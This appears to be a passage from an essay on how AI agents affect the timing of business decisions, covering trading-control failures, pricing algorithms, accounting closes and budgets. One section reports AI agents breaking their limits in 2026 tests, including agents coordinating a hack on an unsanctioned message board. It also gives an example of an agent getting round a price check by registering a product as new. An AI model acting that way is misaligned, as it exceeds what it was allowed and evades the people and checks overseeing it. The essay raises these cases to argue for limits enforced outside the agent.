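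Monitoring failed as well. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, didn't react to 284 alerts about very large orders. The firm had tested its systems one by one but had never followed an order through all of them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend checking a task piece by piece, which carries the same risk.

The existing hard limits stopped more than half of the order, and the slow pace of selling kept most of the remainder off the market. A firm using AI agents could copy that slow pace. If the supermarket chain's agents changed prices in five shops on the first day and the rest on the third, a bad price would do much less damage before somebody noticed it. However, every good price change would also reach the remaining shops two days late.

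Limits can also be too loose for years without anyone noticing. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 settlement over controls that the exchange found inadequate from November 2021 to April 2026, first at the broker Cowen and then at TD Securities, which absorbed it. One limit, based on how much of a stock normally trades in a day, was too high to be much use. Until July 2025 the firm also lacked a proper system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that the firm stopped orders for shares priced above $50 only if they were more than 5% away from the market price, while the exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3%.

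A company can find such gaps by testing its limits. The chain could send its till software a cola price that is 80% too low and see whether the software rejects it, then repeat the test whenever the software changes.

### Unforeseen cases, shared blind spots and evasion

Critics of this kind of oversight argue that people write limits for the failures they can imagine, and that agents will fail in other ways. Knight Capital's experience before its August 2012 trading disaster fits this criticism. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether other systems could send bad orders.

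The best answer is to limit the result as well as the cause. A cap on the day's total loss works whether the loss comes from old code, a misread email or something nobody has thought of. But such caps are crude. A supermarket that stopped its agents whenever daily profit fell 20% below forecast would probably catch a disaster, and would also stop them during a snowstorm. The 100 slightly low prices would never trigger the cap, so the firm would still need to check samples of decisions to find small, steady losses.

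Automated checks have a different problem, which is that a checker may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. Suppose a checker catches 89 of every 100 errors. Adding a second checker that missed errors independently of the first would leave about one uncaught, while adding a copy of the first would leave nearly all 11. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on agents that are too alike makes them more likely to fail together. Even the people and the software in Anthropic's experiment tended to miss the same commands.

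Firms can reduce this risk by choosing checks that work differently from the system being checked. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered. A simple program could have detected that 212 orders had gone in and several million had come out. The chain could similarly compare each price with the supplier's invoice, as long as the comparison didn't use the pack size that the agent had misread.

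The third objection is that an agent may not stay within its limits. AI agents did not always do so in 2026 tests, and OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This is a strong reason to enforce limits outside the agent. If the chain only tells its agent not to move prices by more than 5%, it depends on the agent to comply, which matters much less if the till software enforces the limit and the agent has no password that could change it. The market access rule similarly keeps a broker's financial limits out of its customers' control. FINRA has suggested similar controls for AI agents, including tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

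Even when software outside the agent enforces a limit, the agent can get around it without intending to cheat. If the till software rejects a new coffee price, an agent trying to finish its task might register the coffee as a new product, which has no previous price for the 5% rule to apply to.

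## How far pricing has become continuous

Pricing is a good first test of the four views because software has set prices for decades. At one large American airline, the program that decides how many seats to sell at each fare is more than 25 years old. Nearly all the evidence from real firms is therefore about pricing algorithms, not AI agents. The evidence on AI agents that set prices comes from market simulations reported in 2026, which had no real customers or category managers.

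### How often prices change

Large American retailers changed their prices about twice as often in 2014–17 as in 2008–10. Cavallo (2018), in *More Amazon Effects*, used daily prices from the websites of large chains that sell both in shops and online. Not counting temporary sales, the chains changed about 15% of their prices in an average month in 2008–10, so a price lasted about six and a half months. In 2014–17 they changed 27% a month, and a price lasted a little over three and a half months.

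The speed-up was uneven. Prices of furniture and household goods lasted 14.2 months in the first period and 5.9 in the last, while prices of electronics and leisure goods lasted 13.1 months and then 5.5. Food prices lasted 6.4 months in both. Even in the last period, pricing was far from continuous. Cavallo attributes the change to competition from online sellers, and found that Walmart products that were easy to find on Amazon kept the same price for about 20% less time than others. But the data do not show which chains used pricing software, and the series ends in 2017, long before AI agents.

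Averages also mix firms that price in very different ways. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest US online sellers of these products for a year and a half from April 2018.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
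| A | Any hour | 37% | – |
| B | Any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, before dawn | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2.0% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2.4% | 33% higher |

Retailers A and B evidently watched the others' prices. When D changed a product's price on a Sunday, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual over the next three days, and B did so 34% more often.

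Retailer C could change any price every night but rarely did, so how often a firm can update its prices is a poor guide to how much they change. The weekly retailers could probably have bought faster software, but Brown and MacKay think they would also have had to reorganise, because frequent price changes can clash with a firm's marketing or make stock harder to manage. The interval model in the first section left out these difficulties.

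The price gaps in the last column are hard to interpret because the retailers differ in many ways besides pricing speed. The products are identical and the prices are from the same hour, but shoppers may pay more at a pharmacy chain for reasons unrelated to speed.

### Who uses AI to set prices

Firms do not have to disclose how they set prices, so economists have looked for evidence in job advertisements. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched about 339 million American advertisements from 2010 to early 2024. They classed a job as AI pricing if its advertisement asked for a skill such as machine learning and contained the word "pricing". These jobs made up 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010, 1.61% in 2021 and 1.34% in early 2024. *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, by Avaradi, Liu and Zhao (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco,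 puts the share at 3% in 2025. Part of the increase could come from a difference in method, since this paper mentions cloud computing among the AI skills and the first paper's list doesn't include it.

Job advertisements do reflect some real use of automated pricing. Uber, for example, automated its surge pricing around 2012, and its first AI pricing advertisements appeared in 2013. But a firm may advertise without hiring, or hire a machine-learning specialist and still leave every price to a manager. The method also misses small shops that rent a repricing tool, because they never advertise for such a specialist. It can overstate the use of AI pricing at consultancies, whose recruits presumably work on clients' prices as well as the firm's own. Deloitte is the biggest advertiser of AI pricing jobs, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026). Adams and colleagues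 check their results with business-services firms left out.

Job advertisements also can't show how often a firm changes its prices or whether it uses AI agents. The skills on the list, such as neural networks and recommender systems, belong mostly to people who build pricing algorithms.

Pricing jobs of all kinds fell from 0.93% of job advertisements in 2010 to 0.59% in early 2024. Adams and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is displacing conventional pricing staff, though outsourcing would produce the same pattern. Firms that advertised AI pricing jobs took on staff and grew faster than others. The Kansas City Fed reports that an extra percentage point of AI jobs among a firm's pricing jobs was associated with over 1% more growth in sales, nearly 3% more in employment and 0.3% more in markups (prices relative to costs). These firms were already larger and more productive in 2010, so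 AI pricing may have had little to do with their faster growth.

If AI made prices respond continuously, prices should also react more to changes in the economy. Avaradi and colleagues studied surprise interest-rate rises between 2010 and 2019. Two years after a rise of one percentage point, prices had fallen by an extra 0.17% in industries where the AI pricing share was 1.7 points above average. The researchers call this effect economically small, but a much larger one would be surprising when so few pricing jobs in these industries involved AI.

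### Three departments and one airfare

Airlines come close to what people imagine as continuous pricing, since a program recalculates the offer for every flight every day. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) used one large American airline's internal data on 300,000 flights in 2018 and 2019, along with the program's code. They found that people in three departments decide most of what the program can do. Network planners plan the routes and the size of the aircraft. The pricing department chooses a menu of fares, such as $100, $150 and $200. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will buy at each fare. The program then sets how many seats to offer at each fare.

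The airline's program uses a rule devised by Ken Littlewood, an airline employee. It holds back a seat for a late, high-paying customer as long as the high fare, multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at that fare, is more than the low fare. Suppose the fares are $200 and $100, and the forecast for the number of $200 customers is anywhere from 0 to 40, all equally likely. There is about a 50% chance that more than 20 will come, and 50% of $200 is $100, so the program holds back 20 seats. If an analyst raises the whole forecast by half, to anywhere from 0 to 60, the program holds back 30. Fewer seats are then available at $100, so the flight becomes more expensive even though neither fare has changed.

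The airline's analysts adjusted their forecasts every week, and the forecasts for 93% of flights ended up too high. The pricing department often put fares on the menu that were so low that, even by the revenue management department's own estimates, higher fares would have brought in more money. The inflated forecasts kept the program from selling many of these underpriced seats and cut the share of underpriced flights by up to 60%.

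Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated what would happen if one department at an airline stopped making its mistake and the others carried on as before. Revenue did not rise when they corrected only the forecasts or removed only the low fares. This is awkward for a firm that wants to bring in agents one department at a time. At this airline, an agent that forecast accurately would have removed a mistake that was compensating for another department's mistake.

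The menu of fares also makes prices change less often. The program constantly revised its estimate of what a seat was worth, but even when the estimate moved by more than $100, the price changed only about a fifth of the time because the next fare on the menu was too far away. A typical flight changed price nine times in its last 120 days on sale, while a typical fare on the menu changed once in two years. The program recalculates daily, but it relies on forecasts that people manage weekly and fares that they change much less often.

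These findings come from one airline, and the simulations leave out rivals' reactions. But job listings show the same split between pricing and revenue management at all the major American airlines, and at hotel, cruise and car rental companies.

### Managers who override the software

When a manager has to accept each price, prices can change much less often than the algorithm recommends. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels that bought price recommendations from an outside company. For a given room type and arrival date, the recommendation changed about four times as often as the price, which managers updated about once a month. Accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting a different price meant opening other screens and typing it in. Managers copied the recommendation in 84% of price changes, and when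 the recommendation was more than 10% away from the current price, they did so 95% of the time.

When managers did type in their own price, they moved it by 0.72% for every 1% change the software suggested. Garcia and colleagues think the managers had good reason not to follow the advice fully. The software company wants managers to act, and they are more likely to act on a big suggested change than a small one, so the company has an incentive to exaggerate. Garcia and colleagues estimate that when the best price rose by 10%, the software recommended a rise of about 12%. They inferred this by fitting a model to the data, because nobody observed the exaggeration directly.

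The same model estimates that the managers' decisions reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1% to 2%, compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices by itself would have reduced it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often, and the rest from ending the exaggeration and saving the managers' effort. No hotel made the switch, and the result depends on the model's estimate of how much useful information managers have that the software lacks. Still, that estimate would have to be very wrong for the managers' monthly decisions to do better than the software.

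The fashion chain Zara introduced software that recommended markdowns for clearance sales, and tested it in all its Belgian and Irish stores in the autumn and winter season of 2008. Clearance revenue rose by about 6%, according to *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer*. Zara then adopted the software worldwide, but managers started ignoring it, according to IESE Business School. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca followed seven clearance campaigns and describe managers' lack of trust in such tools as a major obstacle, because it leads them to keep the existing price. Changing the information on managers' screens, but not the calculation behind it, persuaded them to use the software, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

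The 6% is the gain from the new process as a whole, so some of the managers' overrides may have been improvements. At the airline, people's interference with the program at least partly made up for its faults.

### Whether faster pricing helps the firm and its customers

A firm that can reprice every hour has an advantage over one that reprices once a week. The slower firm can benefit too, and customers pay for both firms' gains through higher prices. Brown and MacKay use a model to explain why.

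Suppose two online shops sell similar allergy tablets. Each sells 12 packs a day, minus one for every dollar of its own margin (its price less its costs), plus 0.8 for every dollar of its rival's margin. If both set prices at the same moment, each chooses a margin of $10 and earns a profit of $100 a day. Suppose instead that one shop sets its price on Sunday and the other can respond at any time. The slow shop knows that the fast one would follow a price change part of the way, up or down, so a cut would win few customers. It therefore chooses a margin of $12.35, and the fast shop responds with $10.94. The slow shop earns $104 a day and the fast one $120.

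The fast shop charges less than the slow one, as in the table of retailers, but both charge more than before. Brown and MacKay estimate that for the five real retailers, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' benefit from the market by 4%. These estimates depend on the model. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, a 2026 post by the Bank of England's Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, cites the same research as evidence that fast algorithms bring lower prices. Fast retailers do charge less than slow ones, but the estimated effect on the market is higher prices.

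The best evidence from physical retail comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour suddenly changed. Stations that adopt it may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect better trade, so the researchers relied on decisions that brands made at headquarters, which have less to do with conditions at any one station.

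Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. This suggests that the software didn't help mainly by estimating demand better, since that should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors. The 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors put the average rise at 9% for stations that faced competition. In places with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. According to Savagar and colleagues, the average rise in the published version is 15%, so the older figures may be too low.

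Some arithmetic shows how speed alone could do this. Suppose two stations face each other, each selling 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents and so earning €10 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent for a week and takes all the other's customers, earning €18 an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then earn €9 an hour. Compared with leaving its price alone, the station that cut first ends the week €48 better off if its rival responds after a day, but €159 worse off if the rival responds after an hour. Once both stations have fast software, neither has much reason to cut its price.

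If only one station has the software, it can undercut its slower rival and keep the extra customers for a day, which would explain why margins rose only where both had adopted it. This explanation fits the allergy tablets less well, because there one fast shop is enough to raise prices. Firms may instead have learned to coordinate in some other way. Either way, drivers paid more, and the extra profit was not evidence that the stations were better run.

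### What language models do with prices

AI agents could in principle choose the rules and inputs, a job that people at the airline still do. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 are relevant to this.

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people design pricing algorithms on a dashboard like those that Amazon sellers use. Each participant chose a starting price between 2 and 10, and rules for what to do after winning or losing a sale. Two participants' algorithms then competed for a round of 50 periods, and the cheaper one made the sale in each period. Participants could change their rules only between rounds. Each seller earned an average of 1 per period if both algorithms stayed at 2, and 5 if both stayed at 10.

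The final sample had 966 people. Warning them about price wars raised prices, and prices rose most when the dashboard also offered a one-click rule that started at a price of 10 and then copied the rival's price. Access to a chatbot for advice made no significant difference by itself, although 74% of those who had only the chatbot used it.

The researchers then replaced the people with language models. Models built to reason through a problem before answering charged substantially more than people had, largely because many of them chose to copy the rival's price. Models without that ability tended to undercut each other and ended up with low prices. The human participants were not professional sellers, and a market with two sellers and one product is very simple.

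*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which language models set prices themselves. Two sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one took the whole market, which normally drives prices down to cost. When both sellers' models chose a new price every period after reading the full record of both sellers' prices, prices stayed well above cost. When the model instead saw a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan once every 25 periods, prices fell close to the competitive level. Further tests, in a market where the two products differed, suggested that the gap in prices came mainly from what the agent could see. Each variant had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

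Sellers might have a reason to use such agents anyway. Against four older learning algorithms, the agent that updated every 25 periods earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them. That advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. One of these earned 71% of the combined profit against an agent that repriced every period.

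Updating every 25 periods also saves money, because a call to a language model costs far more than a step of an ordinary algorithm. A firm might therefore use an agent to revise a pricing plan occasionally and cheap software to carry it out. The agent would then have the role of the airline's analysts, and managers would still decide what information it receives. A category manager may give the agent a live feed of rivals' prices, thinking it harmless, and end up with prices that attract the attention of competition authorities.

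### Which view the evidence favours

Pricing gives the most support to the view that people can supervise by setting limits and handling exceptions. At the airline, people set the menu and the forecasts, and the program sells seats within them. Garcia and colleagues report that some companies that sell pricing software already apply changes automatically within an agreed range and ask a person to approve anything outside it. None of these studies measured how often such ranges let a bad price through, so they are better evidence that the arrangement is popular and fast than that it is safe.

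The hotels strongly support the view that human steps set the pace of decisions, since most of their potential gain was lost while recommendations waited for a manager. They give less support to the idea that human review has become a formality. Hotel managers left most recommendations unanswered, although they copied the recommendation 84% of the time when they did respond, and Zara's managers resisted the software altogether. Managers in these firms more often did too little with the advice than accepted it without scrutiny. That could change if accepting recommendations became the default.

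The idea that decisions become continuous and firms become flatter has the weakest support. Two of five leading online retailers still repriced once a week in 2019, American food prices stayed unchanged for as long in 2017 as in 2008, and the firms that advertised for AI pricing staff were growing. Most of this evidence is too old to rule out a change since AI agents arrived. But pricing algorithms had already removed much of the work of calculating a price, and the remaining delays came from menus, forecasts and approvals.

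Pricing should also be one of the easier decisions to hand over to software. A hotel that charges too much for a room sees bookings fall short within days, a result that software can record as a number, and it can lower the price by a few dollars and check again. With a budget, a firm may wait a year to find out whether the decision was right, and by then it has hired the people and signed the leases. Feedback on prices can still mislead. A petrol station's profit may rise because its software predicts customers' behaviour better or because the station has stopped competing for them, and the firm can't tell which from the profit alone.

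## Whether accounts, budgets and plans become continuous

A hotel that charges too much sees its bookings fall within days, but a firm finds out how the whole business did only when its accountants close the books. To do this, they match bank records to invoices, assign each payment to an account such as rent or wages, estimate costs that have no invoice yet, and finalise the month's figures. In Deloitte's illustrative example, AI cut the monthly close from six to eight working days to three or four.

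### A faster month-end

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT registered their study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), in October 2024 and reported results in 2025. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed more than 200,000 transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's AI accounting software. The software can suggest an account for each transaction and gives a confidence score.

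Accountants who used AI closed the books 7.5 days sooner than those who did not. They supported 55% more clients a week, spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, and kept ledgers with 12% more detail. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), which quotes the paper, reports that accountants using AI closed about 14 days after month-end, compared with an average of nearly 22.

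That is a large gain for the accountants, but a smaller one for the managers who use the figures. June's accounts remain the latest available until July's are ready, so if each close takes 21.6 days, the latest accounts are on average 36.6 days out of date (21.6 plus half a month). A 14.1-day close reduces this to 29.1 days, about a fifth less. Closing every week, with the same 14.1-day delay, would reduce it to 17.6 days, but the accountants in the study still closed once a month.

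The 7.5-day figure also comes from comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't. Choi and Xie say in the registration that the firms in their field data selected themselves, and well-organised firms may both buy new software early and close quickly. Only about 10% of the surveyed accountants, some 28 people, used AI daily, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The time saved on data entry was roughly 3.5 hours a week, or about two working days a month across all of an accountant's clients. That saving cannot by itself bring every client's close forward by 7.5 days. The rest may come from sorting transactions as they arrive instead of letting them pile up, or from differences between the firms unrelated to AI.

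The 55% also needs careful reading, because AI users did not have significantly more unique clients, according to CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025). Both findings could be right if AI users went back to the same clients more often, which would itself be a move away from monthly work. The 12% is based on how many different accounts the accountants used, which doesn't show whether they chose the right ones. A ledger that splits "travel" into flights and hotels has more detail, but an accountant can still record a flight under hotels.

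Choi and Xie also ran an experiment in which they planned to assign AI help to accountants by coin toss. In the pilot, those who got it sorted transactions faster and more accurately. This is the best evidence that AI caused an improvement, but it covers sorting transactions, not closing the books. The experiment also found a new risk: accountants could make more mistakes if they relied on the AI when its suggestions for a transaction conflicted. MIT Sloan reports that they tended to follow the AI in such cases anyway.

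When the software flags a suggestion as uncertain, senior accountants step in, while junior staff are more likely to accept it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. More experienced accountants also use AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which are estimates of costs a firm has run up but not yet been billed for. If the chain's electricity bill for June arrives in August, somebody has to estimate it in July.

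### Closing the books without an accountant

AI agents working without help do worst at this kind of estimate. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading AI models on 160 month-end tasks set in ten invented companies. The tasks, and the criteria for a correct answer, were written by 42 accounting experts. Each model attempted each task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right in at least one attempt, or more than 2.6% (about four tasks) in all eight. Every model had its lowest or joint-lowest score on accruals and the schedules behind them.

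A bigger budget per task helped only some of the models. An agent set-up that resembled a real accounting deployment raised scores by just 1.2 points on average. Between 59% and 79% of the failures the researchers classified in the top three models were reasoning failures, so the agents had often found the right files but drawn the wrong conclusion.

The test is probably harder than an ordinary month's close, because its designers planted contradictions in the companies' files. Developers have also released stronger models since July 2026, so these scores may well understate what agents can do now. But a close is a series of tasks, and the chance of getting them all right falls quickly as the series gets longer. If an agent gets each of 20 tasks right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. A person will have to check the result for a good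 while yet, and that person needs a point at which the figures stop changing.

The agents that software makers offer for this work seem to fit inside the existing financial close. A catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that prepare accruals, match invoices between companies in the same group and look for unusual entries, all under the heading of the financial close. One description includes a figure of 90% faster resolution of exceptions, but a catalogue entry isn't evidence that an agent achieved this.

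A firm can update its ledger every hour, but to calculate its profit for June it still needs a cut-off at the end of the month, and somebody has to decide which costs fall on each side of it. Without that cut-off, nobody can compare this June's profit with last June's.

### Why a budget is harder to update than a report

The accounts record what has happened, so a more up-to-date version is nearly always better. A budget serves several purposes at once. Suppose the supermarket chain's budget for the next quarter shows $2 million of profit from drinks. That figure is a forecast, but it also helps determine how much money the drinks manager gets for buying stock, and it is a promise that the manager's boss will bring up in October.

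A forecast should change whenever there is news, but a target that changes with it no longer holds the manager to anything. Suppose the manager signs a bad deal with a supplier that costs the chain $100,000, and the agents lower the forecast from $2 million to $1.9 million. If the target automatically follows the forecast, it falls too, and the manager meets it exactly despite the bad deal. Likewise, if a manager finds an extra $100,000, the target rises by the same amount and the manager gets no credit for the effort.

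Fixed promises also cause trouble. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, argues that tying pay to budgets makes managers lie when the firm sets the target and then game the results to reach it. He gives the example of a sales executive at a beverage company who forecast too little demand so that the forecast would be easy to beat. The operations staff believed the number, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season. At a maker of heavy equipment, managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales early, then paid to finish them in a warehouse there, which earned the managers their bonuses but reduced the company's profit.

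Jensen blames the way bonuses depend on the target. A typical scheme pays no bonus below 80% of the target, a lump sum at 80%, more as results improve, and no more beyond 120%. A manager just short of 80% will pull sales forward from next year. A manager who can't reach 80%, or is about to pass 120%, will push sales into next year. Jensen would keep the budget but make pay rise in a straight line with results, regardless of the target. If the drinks manager gets 1% of the profit, a profit of $1.8 million earns them $18,000 whether the target was $1.5 million or $2 million, so they have no reason to argue for a low target.

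Jensen thinks productivity could rise by 50% to 100% in places with such schemes, but admits that the evidence for this is not extensive. His best estimate comes from the secret records that one man kept in a machine shop and published in 1952.

Forecasting agents would make some of this lying harder. Head office at the beverage company could have compared the executive's number with one built from shops' actual sales. Better forecasts would not have stopped the machines from being sent to the Netherlands, because that trick did not depend on a false prediction. An agent has no bonus to protect, but a firm that tells it to reach $2 million by 30 September gives it much the same reason to pull sales forward.

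### Firms that tried to do without

The Beyond Budgeting movement, a group of consultants and finance managers, has argued since the 1990s that firms should scrap the annual budget. Jeremy Hope and Robin Fraser made its case in a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, which Meister (2003) summarises. They propose rolling forecasts, which firms usually update every three months and which always cover the same length of time ahead. With no fixed profit target and no penalty for missing one, people have much less reason to distort the numbers. Firms would judge managers against their peers.

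Hope and Fraser's main example is the Swedish bank Svenska Handelsbanken, which dropped budgets in the early 1970s. Its branches set their own goals and compete with each other, and all employees get an equal share of a company-wide profit pool. The bank then beat its Scandinavian rivals on earnings per share, costs relative to income and customer satisfaction. But it also had only three layers of management and an unusual pay scheme, so it's hard to know how much of its success came from having no budget. Hope and Fraser were also campaigning for companies to drop budgets, which gave them a reason to pick a bank that had done well.

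Few firms followed. Bhimani, Sivabalan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 380 firms for *Annual budgets and rolling budgets use in UK and Australian firms* and found that 96.5% used an annual budget. Only 29.3% prepared a rolling budget, which is more detailed than a rolling forecast. Three-quarters of the firms with both kinds of budget said the two were equally important.

In the survey, 68.9% of firms without a rolling budget agreed that it took too much time to prepare and update. About a third said the future was too hard to predict, and 23% mentioned resistance from employees. Agents that gather figures and draft revisions could remove much of the most common objection, so rolling budgets ought to spread. If they don't, that would count against the view that decisions are becoming continuous.

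Firms will probably keep annual budgets even if planning becomes continuous, because they use annual and rolling budgets for different purposes. Managers rated rolling budgets higher only as a source of information for decisions. They rated annual budgets higher for judging managers and business units and for controlling resources. Only 15.6% of those with rolling budgets reported penalties for missing the targets in them, and 28.9% said that senior managers used them to decide on promotions. These firms already update their forecasts while keeping the targets they hold managers to fairly fixed, and they adopted this practice without AI agents.

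Firms that tried to go further had mixed results. Kihn, in *Budgeting changes and success*, questioned the same 28 units of large Finnish manufacturers in 2004 and again in 2016–17. Almost all still had budgets, and more used rolling ones. Kihn also reviews earlier case studies. In one multinational that told its units to stop budgeting, one of the three units studied complied, while another went back to a traditional budget. A bank's attempt stalled soon after it began. In a survey of 80 organisations that had adopted Beyond Budgeting at least in part, managers had trouble coordinating long-term investment without a fixed annual budget. This makes sense, since a chain planning to open a shop in two years needs its property, finance and hiring departments to rely on the same number in the meantime.

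### Planners who change the forecast

Ordering stock seems better suited to continuous decisions than budgeting. As a shop sells coffee, software can forecast next week's sales and order more. There is little evidence on AI agents doing this. Few firms had scaled agents in manufacturing by mid-2026, and firms that report on their own agents seldom include a comparison group. The better studies cover older forecasting software and the planners who correct its forecasts.

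In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies with what customers then bought. At three of the companies, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward changes were less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic. In a field experiment published in 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha found that letting merchants at a car parts retailer override the software's stocking decisions reduced profits by nearly 6% on average, although overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing.

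A planner who makes a big change usually knows something, such as that a large customer is about to leave, while one who raises a forecast from 410 jars to 425 is probably guessing. The chain could therefore let the software order without approval and ask planners only for changes above, say, 20%, with a reason attached. This takes less work than reviewing every order and would probably give better results. The hotels are different, because managers there mostly hurt the firm by doing nothing. A planner's view deserves more weight for a product in its first months, when the forecast has little history behind it.

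Even with perfect software, the chain would not control all of its schedule. A forecast can change every hour, but if the lorry leaves the warehouse once a day, the chain only needs to decide once a day what goes on it. A supplier who needs six weeks' notice for a promotion wants one order, not 40 revisions.

### What a monthly review does besides deciding

Managers grumble about monthly reviews and spend much of the time in them on things that agents could do better. But a long-running review is also an organisational routine, a repeated pattern of joint work that several people know and rely on. In the classic account, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described routines as a firm's memory, because people remember how to do things together by doing them, and as a truce between people whose interests conflict.

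The truce matters for budgets. The chain's drinks manager and frozen food manager both want the same extra warehouse space before a hot summer, and the finance director wants less stock altogether. An agent can estimate what each use of the space would earn, but it can't make the losing manager accept the estimate, and a manager who thinks it is wrong will look for a way round it. In a quarterly meeting, the loser at least hears the reasons and gets something to bargain with next time. Changing the allocation every day could reopen the argument each time.

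Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland added in 2003 that a routine is never quite the same twice. People share an idea of how the review goes but carry it out differently from month to month. Somebody might ask in March why returns are up in two shops, and if the question proves useful, it could be on the agenda by June. An agent could repeat the agenda perfectly every night, but unless someone still asks questions that aren't on it, the agenda would stay much as it was when the firm handed it over.

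Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) extend this worry to software in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. People learn by trying different things and thinking about why they worked, so a firm with many people develops a variety of methods. The researchers propose that when a learned model replaces those people, the firm ends up with fewer ways of doing a job and knows less about why its methods work. Eight category managers might plan for Christmas in eight ways, one of which might suit a year when customers suddenly have less money. A single model trained on years when customers had more money would produce only one plan.

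This is only a theory, and firms may gain more from better average decisions than they lose in variety. A firm could also run several different models. Some experimental evidence supports one part of the theory, that people who start out with machine predictions don't build up the skill themselves. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* found this when the predictions were taken away. Junior accountants who accept flagged suggestions may be in the same position. The monthly review is one of the few places where they watch a senior colleague question a number in detail, and no estimate of the hours that agents would save accounts for this learning.

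### A quarterly budget with a daily forecast

Suppose the chain sets budgets for July to September. The drinks manager promises $2 million of profit and gets $6 million to spend on stock, and the frozen food manager gets $4 million. Agents update the forecasts every night. In June, the managers also agree two rules. The drinks target will change only in line with national drinks sales, so that nobody is blamed or praised for the effects of the weather. The agents may shift up to $250,000 of stock money between categories during the quarter without asking, and the two managers and the finance director decide on anything beyond that.

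July is cold, and after four weeks the forecast for drinks has dropped to $1.8 million. The agents calculate that $400,000 of the drinks money would earn more in frozen ready meals.

| | June | After week 4 | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks profit, forecast or actual | $2.00m | $1.80m | $1.78m |
| Drinks target | $2.00m | $2.00m | $1.85m |
| Stock money, drinks | $6.0m | $5.75m, then $5.6m | $5.6m |
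| Stock money, frozen food | $4.0m | $4.25m, then $4.4m | $4.4m |

The agents move $250,000 that night, and the other $150,000 moves a week later, after a short meeting. If every $100,000 earns $1,000 a week more in frozen food than in drinks, moving the whole sum at once would have earned an extra $36,000 over the remaining nine weeks, while moving it in two steps earns $34,500. The week's wait costs $1,500 but gives the drinks manager a chance to say that a large outdoor festival in August is missing from the data. If the chain had left the money in drinks until the next quarterly budget, it would have earned none of the $36,000.

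By the end of September, national drinks sales are 7.5% lower than the chain assumed, so the target falls from $2 million to $1.85 million. The manager is $70,000 short and has to explain why. Most of the shortfall, $50,000, comes from taking two weeks to respond to a supplier's price increase. The manager would have had no shortfall to explain if the target had followed the forecast, and would mostly have been explaining the effect of the weather if it had stayed at $2 million.

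If the chain paid the manager 1% of the profit, as Jensen recommends, the bonus would be $17,800 under any of these targets. The manager would have had no reason to argue for a low target in June, but the cold July would have cut the bonus by $1,500. A firm has to choose between pay that depends partly on luck and targets that managers have a reason to bargain over.

The worked case favours the agents in one respect, because a buyer can often redirect money for stock within weeks. Wages and rent are harder to change, and the chain couldn't drop a lease days after signing it just because the forecast had changed. So agents can sort transactions, update forecasts and move small sums within agreed limits every day. But there are good reasons to keep fixed dates for closing the accounts, setting targets, approving large or irreversible spending and settling arguments between departments.

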